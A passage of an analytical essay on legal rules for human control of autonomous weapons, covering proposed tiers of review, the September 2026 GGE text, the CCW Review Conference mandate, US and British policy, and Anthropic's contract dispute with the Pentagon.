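Applying all eight rules to every attack would waste effort on sea mines and leave ships unable to defend themselves. The expected-loss calculation supports stronger checks where a mistake would do more harm. According to Varella, Ireland suggested factors for deciding how much control a weapon needs, including whether civilians are likely to be present, how hard the target is to distinguish and how predictable the system is. A law could set four levels based on these factors and the stakes.

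| What the attack might hit | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Incoming missiles and drones, or sea mines | Automatic fire within narrow limits, with supervision where possible, and logs |
| Military vehicles and radars in areas known to be empty of civilians | Approval before launch; limits on area, time, objects examined and strikes; logs |
| People, buildings, or anything that civilians might be in or near | Confirmation of each engagement, no fire by default, an independent source, a right to refuse, logs, and reviewers who have passed a performance test |
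| Anything that could start a nuclear war, or one order that sets off many attacks | All the rules for attacks near civilians, plus two separate approvals and a coded lock, with no waivers |

Minimum review times would apply only to targets that can wait, such as most buildings. A fixed minimum for all targets would have penalised the pilot who spent four minutes watching soldiers unload mortar rounds, even though that pilot had a better basis for a decision than an officer who spent ten minutes on a summary.

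Under these levels, the tank-hunting drone would be legal over empty steppe if its crew searched a much smaller area, and illegal near a village. Using the ranked list would be legal only if the officer had an independent source and passed the test.

Human Rights Watch has argued against letting the context of use determine how much human control a weapon needs. It told delegates that weapons which seem safe in remote areas are likely to spread or be misused once they exist. It would first consider how much human control a weapon allows, then decide where, if anywhere, people may use it. The danger is real, because a drone built for empty steppe can also work in a town. Engineers could build in geographical limits, but the buyer or a later software update might remove them.

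Tiers also give commanders a reason to describe a target as less sensitive than it is. Gubrud and Altmann favour a single rule that a person must decide on every use of force, with a narrow exception for defence. Such a rule is easier to teach and leaves less room for argument, but armies would probably either reject it for battlefields where communications are jammed, which is where they most want autonomy, or comply by rushing approvals.

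The most damaging objection is that the mistake that makes an attack a disaster can also assign it to the wrong level of checking. The crew of the Vincennes thought they were shooting at a fighter. The file on Minab apparently described a military compound. Under rules that depended on what people believed about the targets, both attacks might have received less checking than they needed.

A law can reduce this risk by setting the level according to what the target might be if the file is wrong. Any building in a town would count as possibly civilian, regardless of its label in the database, and so would any aircraft near an air route. When nobody knows whether civilians are present, the stricter level would apply. This would move many targets to the stricter level. If 300 of the 1,000 daily proposals needed ten minutes each and the rest took 20 seconds, review would take about 54 staff-hours,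 or roughly seven officers on eight-hour shifts.

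## Where the rules on human control of weapons stand

No treaty in force requires a person to confirm an attack. The closest thing to an international standard is the nonbinding text that the GGE adopted by consensus in September 2026. Governments have their own policies, and in 2026 one AI company tried to set a limit through a contract.

### What the September text asks for

The group's chair records the adoption as Friday 4 September, but AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday. The chair had told delegates on Friday evening to "stop the clock". Delegates bargained until the end, and a week later Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

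Under the December 2025 draft, autonomous weapons could be used lawfully only with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States "should" ensure this through a list of measures. The table compares that draft with what delegates said about the text during and just after the final week.

| Duty | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapons only as the law allows | "May only" | "Must" |
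| Exercise judgement and control | "Is needed" | Required, but people can exercise control indirectly |
| Keep a responsible chain of command | "Should" | In the drafts of the final week |
| Limit target types, duration and area | "Should" | Chair's proposal required that users "can" do so |
| Limit the number of engagements | "Should" | Missing from the chair's proposal; several states and the ICRC asked for it back |
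| Stop the system from making major changes to its own mission parameters | "Should" | In the draft of 3 September; France later listed such limits as absent |
| Be able to deactivate the weapon | "Should" | Chair's proposal required that users "can" do so |
| Conduct legal reviews | "Should" | "Must", according to Türkiye's list |
| Refrain from making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | "Shall" | Deleted |

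Türkiye named six paragraphs that use "must", and said there were others. The six include the requirement to use the weapons lawfully and a ban on using any whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. They do not include paragraph 36, which contains the practical measures on human control. The chair's proposal earlier that week used phrases such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" for these measures. Bangladesh objected that this risked turning essential safeguards into options, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Canada, by contrast, said the measures were neither existing obligations nor a list that states had to follow in full.

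The ICRC pointed out that the measures required little even if states treated all of them as compulsory. They set no maximum area or time. A user had to be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, but did not have to do either. A commander could therefore choose a very large area and a very long search and still comply, as under the Pentagon's directive. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate is a stronger constraint on such a mission.

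The December draft had a rule on mission parameters, which also covered changes made through machine learning while the weapon was in use. It is uncertain how much of that rule survived. On 3 September the chair told delegates that he had switched to the word "material" because terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous. In its statement the next evening, Türkiye still treated paragraph 36(d) as a rule of this kind. But France told a preparatory meeting the following week that limits on a system's changes to its parameters were among the elements missing from the report. Either the group cut the rule in its last hours, or France thought that what remained was too limited to count.

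Other losses are clearer. The chair deleted the paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. According to a United Nations transcript, he said a future negotiation could take it up. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand and others regretted the deletion. Chile also objected that the revised draft no longer gave explainability the same standing as predictability, reliability and traceability, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. By July, the draft no longer contained December's restriction to military objects. After the adoption, Panama said the report lacked ethical considerations and some of the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

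The rule on legal reviews seems to have moved the other way, from "should" to "must". This adds less than it appears to, because the first Additional Protocol already requires its parties to review new weapons, and Türkiye, which is not a party, said it would conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

### "Control and human judgment"

The most revealing change was from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" now describes only the judgement.

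Israel said it wanted the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person had to control the weapon throughout its operation, whereas people might exercise judgement through the weapon's design, settings, mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain also preferred the new word order, arguing that human mechanisms are only part of the control an attack may need and that concentrating on one moment could lead states to neglect the rest of a weapon's life. Greece, Panama and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one. Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns.

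Ireland proposed that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system was operating, which would have come close to requiring a human on the loop. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy. The objection is sound for missile defence, but the proposal could have exempted missile defence and kept the requirement for every other weapon.

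As Italy described it, the final text allows people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh had warned that this phrase should not reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural. Whether it does depends on how early people can make an indirect decision and still have it count as control. In 2025 the chair asked delegates whether people could exercise control before a system selects and engages a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The word "indirectly" suggests they can, with no limit on how far in advance.

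The United States objected in June 2025 that human control is not a requirement of IHL. The objection is partly right. No rule of IHL uses the phrase, and a soldier who fires a guided missile does not control it in flight. Even the ICRC told delegates that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon. But it argued that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. On this view, the United States is right that the law does not always require direct control over the weapon, but it is wrong if it means that an attacker may launch one without being able to foresee the results.

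By September the United States was praising the paragraphs on control and human judgement, telling the preparatory meeting that they explained why both are necessary to comply with international humanitarian law. It could say this without giving up its objection, because the text treats control as a means of obeying existing law. States that want confirmation of each attack had hoped the text would require it even when an attack without confirmation would be lawful, but it does not.

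### Türkiye's reading, and the officer with the list

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye asked for its interpretation to be recorded. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no legal obligations and that each "must" applies to a state only to the extent of that state's existing duties. It also said that accepting those paragraphs did not mean accepting them as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. In its view, references to control and human judgement add no standard to IHL and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Paragraph 36(d) would still let a weapon navigate and protect itself within parameters a person had authorised.

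Türkiye's view of the text's legal status does not bind the other 127 states, but it was not unusual. France and Portugal, which both supported the draft, also reminded delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty. Panama said that because the elements are not binding, nobody can use them to weaken existing prohibitions on indiscriminate attacks or the duty to hold violators accountable.

The text mostly does not cover decision-support systems. Its duties apply only to weapons covered by paragraph 25, so they do not extend to the officer's ranked list unless the system can also strike without approval.

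The December draft called on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, and Peru praised similar provisions in the September draft. Those provisions apply to autonomous weapons, some of which have nobody approving the target, but not to the officer who approves targets from a list, even though that officer is the most exposed to the bias and provides the only safeguard.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

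The GGE, which could only recommend next steps, asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

Governments set out their positions at the preparatory meeting in September, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records.

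Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with international humanitarian law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control, so a rule on those terms would give other states little to check.

The United States asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings each year. It also wanted subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they apply IHL to these weapons. At the conference, it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. More time and expertise would help with problems such as deciding when a software update calls for a new legal review, but would also postpone any binding rule.

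European states took different positions. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. Switzerland also wanted a legally binding instrument, but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France said it could support negotiations and would work for a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain emphasised broad support and preserving the consensus, without calling for a treaty.

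Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. They were a large majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the convention makes decisions by consensus.

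On 21 November the conference gave the GGE 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

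Both judgements have some merit. The new mandate is to produce an instrument, rather than elements of one as before. But leaving the legal form until last makes it hard for drafters to decide how strong the wording should be, because governments tend to demand weaker wording when they think a text may bind them than when they expect it to be voluntary. A state that opposes a treaty can spend two years weakening the text on the grounds that it might become binding, and then refuse to make it binding.

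The UN General Assembly can get around the consensus rule because it can decide by vote. In October 2026, 163 states voted in one of its committees for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Such a vote shows broad political support but creates no legal duty, and a state that votes yes may still oppose a treaty. The Assembly can also start negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state joined that treaty, and states with autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty negotiated this way. Russia, India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against moving the work to another forum or splitting it between forums. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate, so its objection is not simply a way to avoid a treaty.

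### National plans in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the Pentagon's directive remains the main rule on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A statute would be harder to change. In 2026 a Senate panel approved provisions on autonomous weapons for the 2027 defence bill, but they become law only if both chambers pass a final bill that includes them and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

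The deputy secretary of defense can waive the directive's senior reviews, a weakness that a statute could fix. Congress could forbid waivers, refuse to fund weapons that haven't been reviewed, or require a report on each waiver. Congress would have more trouble enforcing a rule about the quality of human judgement, because legislators rarely see what an officer had on the screen before approving a strike.

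Britain's plans focus mainly on building faster targeting networks. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed a "digital targeting web" for 2027 that would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. For example, a satellite or ship might find a target and an aircraft or drone might attack it. Ministers assigned more than £1 billion to the plan.

Strikes made through the network can still require human approval, but it is harder to tell where that approval happens, because the person who authorises the strike may be far from both the sensor and the weapon and may know the target only through the network. Britain has argued in Geneva that human control is exercised throughout a weapon's life. That argument suits a system like this, but it also makes it easier for each person involved to assume that someone else checked the target. British policy calls for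 human involvement appropriate to the context, which leaves the government to decide how much checking each link in the network needs.

### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026, a public dispute arose over Anthropic's terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

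Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reasons in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that partly autonomous weapons were vital to defending democracies and that fully autonomous ones might become so. But he objected that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no person involved. The company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability. His argument left room for Anthropic to change its position as models improved.

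Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use the models for either purpose, and that the law and the department's own policies already set the limits. Their stronger argument was that a supplier should not have a say over military operations. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer for how armed forces fight, and a commander needs to know that software will keep working in a crisis. But the assurance that it had no such plans weakens the Pentagon's case, since an exception for those uses would have restricted it little at the time.

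On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It gave more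 weight to the government's control of military technology during a war than to one company's financial losses.

Both rulings were interim and concerned how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether autonomous weapons need human approval. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the two exceptions, because a government can choose a supplier with other terms.

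The dispute shows that a limit set by contract covers only one company's product, which the customer can replace. Such a limit may also be hard to enforce, because a supplier whose model runs on classified networks may not know how officers use its output. Amodei's exception would not have covered the ranked list in any case, because an officer approves each building.

### Who is bound, and what follows a breach

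These instruments differ more in their legal force than in their wording.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| IHL | States, armed groups and individuals | Prosecution for war crimes; a state may owe reparation |
| September 2026 GGE text | Nobody by itself | Criticism from other states, unless the act also breaks IHL |
| Future CCW instrument | States that accept it, if it is a binding protocol | Depends on what the drafters include |
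| General Assembly resolution | No state, as a matter of law | Political pressure |
| Pentagon directive | The department's staff and forces | Discipline, or refusal to approve the weapon |
| Provisions in a US defence bill | Nobody until enacted, then those they name, usually the Pentagon | Hearings, loss of funding, or penalties that Congress writes in |
| Supplier's contract | The company and its customer | Termination or a lawsuit |

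International humanitarian law (IHL) is the only entry that already binds every side in a war and can lead to a prison sentence, but it is the least specific about human approval. If the officer with the list mistakenly approves a school as a target after a twenty-second review, a prosecutor would have to show more than haste, because war crimes generally require intent or, in some cases, recklessness. The state could still be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions, but another government or an international body would have to press the claim, and would need records that the state holds.
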